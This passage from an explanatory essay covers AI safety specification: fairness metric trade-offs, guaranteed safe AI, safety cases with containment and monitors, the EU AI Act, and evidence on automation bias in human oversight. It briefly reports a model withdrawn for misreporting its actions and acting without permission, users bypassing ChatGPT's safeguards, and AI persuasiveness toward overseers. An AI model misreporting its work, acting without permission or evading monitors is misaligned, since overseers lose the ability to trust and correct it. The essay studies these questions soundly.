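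A court could try to settle the question by telling the software to minimise the total harm from its mistakes. Somebody would then have to decide how many wrongful detentions are as bad as one crime the court failed to prevent. Chouldechova cites estimates in which a missed offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice remains, as we would expect from the regress argument about specifications, but it is harder to notice when it is expressed as a number.

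The right choice also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. A COMPAS flag can lead to a harsher penalty, so a false positive is a serious injustice. A flag from the hospital software brought help, so the worst mistake was to miss someone who needed it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that fairness measures should be used carefully in medicine because patients and the consequences of errors differ between settings. Base rates may be misleading too. Courts usually know about new arrests, not new crimes, so heavier policing of one group can raise its apparent rate of reoffending.

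### Guaranteed safe AI

A decision to release a powerful AI system can affect far more people than a court's risk score. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of such systems should offer something closer to a proof of safety. Their approach uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI system that designs drugs, the specification might limit how toxic a molecule can be, and the world model would predict each molecule's toxicity.

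Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

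Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this guarantee soon weakens: if ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

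Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument may show that accurate models are possible, but people also need to be able to inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for many ways people might behave and requiring the system to be safe in every case. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

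Specifying harm is the harder problem, and Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A risky operation, for example, may save one patient and kill another. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a model believes.

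Dalrymple and colleagues reply that people can often replace "harm" with a proxy that is easier to state. Engineers already do this for narrower systems, for example by proving limits on how likely a robot is to hit something. Developers could also use several specifications at once, in case one of them is wrong. A safety specification also has to be something a system can satisfy completely. For example, once a drug is below the toxicity limit, the system gains nothing by lowering the measured toxicity further, so it has less reason to exploit flaws in the measure than if it had to get the best possible score.

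Cost was also a proxy, and it failed badly. But unlike a ranking, a safety limit can be made stricter than necessary. A very low toxicity limit would rule out some useful drugs, but most of its mistakes would be cautious ones. Hospitals couldn't be cautious in this way, because each place they gave to one patient was unavailable to another. Even strict limits protect people only from harms that somebody thought to include. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally do this by collective deliberation.

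### Safety cases

AI companies have no such guarantee for their most capable models. Some are adopting a weaker method from other dangerous industries, called the *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a training run is acceptably safe, and divides it into narrower ones, such as that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors would stop it if it did. Each narrow claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out.

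OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the documents should cover how the company trains, contains and monitors the model. A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If nobody acknowledges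 a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent is a sensible safeguard, because people who have written a long argument have trouble seeing what it leaves out. But the reviewers all work for a company that falls behind its rivals whenever it stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the plan but worried about relying on lists of risks, and doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, since the attempt is evidence about the model.

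The plan applied only to training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, and did not cover when a company could release a model. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to act without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

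On 1 December InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Models could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold. The rule would then fail for the same reason as the health score, because the proxy no longer tracked what people cared about. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity,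 which should reduce that risk.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. These include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and health services, scoring people's credit and assessing how likely someone is to reoffend. Before selling such a system, its provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements for risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers do the assessment themselves. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

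Much of the assessment is verification, but it also depends on judgment. A provider must show, for example, that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act also requires providers to look for bias in their training data. A provider could easily have missed the fault in the hospital software by examining only the accuracy of its cost predictions, but would have found it by comparing costs with illness.

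The Act requires providers to design each system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It also requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

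### Do human overseers catch errors?

The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, but awareness may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans, an ordinary part of their job, and showed them grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested grade was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced graded only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

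People sometimes do much better at rejecting wrong AI recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had their own evidence, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. By contrast, a radiologist looking at a scan has only the image that the AI system is supposed to have read.

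Independent evidence doesn't always help. In the hospital programme, doctors made the enrolment decision for many of the patients the software ranked. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the software's bias. The doctors considered one patient at a time, while the bias was visible only in a comparison of thousands.

Overseers can also make a system's decisions worse by overruling correct ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, and an overseer reverses 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If the system makes 300 mistakes, she corrects 180 and adds 70, which leaves 190. If a better system makes only 50 mistakes, she corrects 30 and adds 95, which leaves 115, more than twice as many as the system made alone. At these rates, she reduces the number of mistakes only if the system is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

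Experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better. But an average can hide what matters most to an overseer, because stopping one disaster may justify a hundred needless corrections to small decisions.

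Future overseers may also face systems that are good at persuading them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study didn't test whether AI can persuade an overseer to approve a mistake, and an official with records to consult may be harder to persuade than a member of the public. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt oversight that consists of asking the system to explain itself, since a persuasive explanation can be wrong.

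Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Such a policy can then make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to the official who approved them. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show evidence that its overseers can do the job and to win public approval for using the system. An agency could collect some of that evidence by planting mistakes in a trial run to see whether overseers catch them, as experts can do with research papers.
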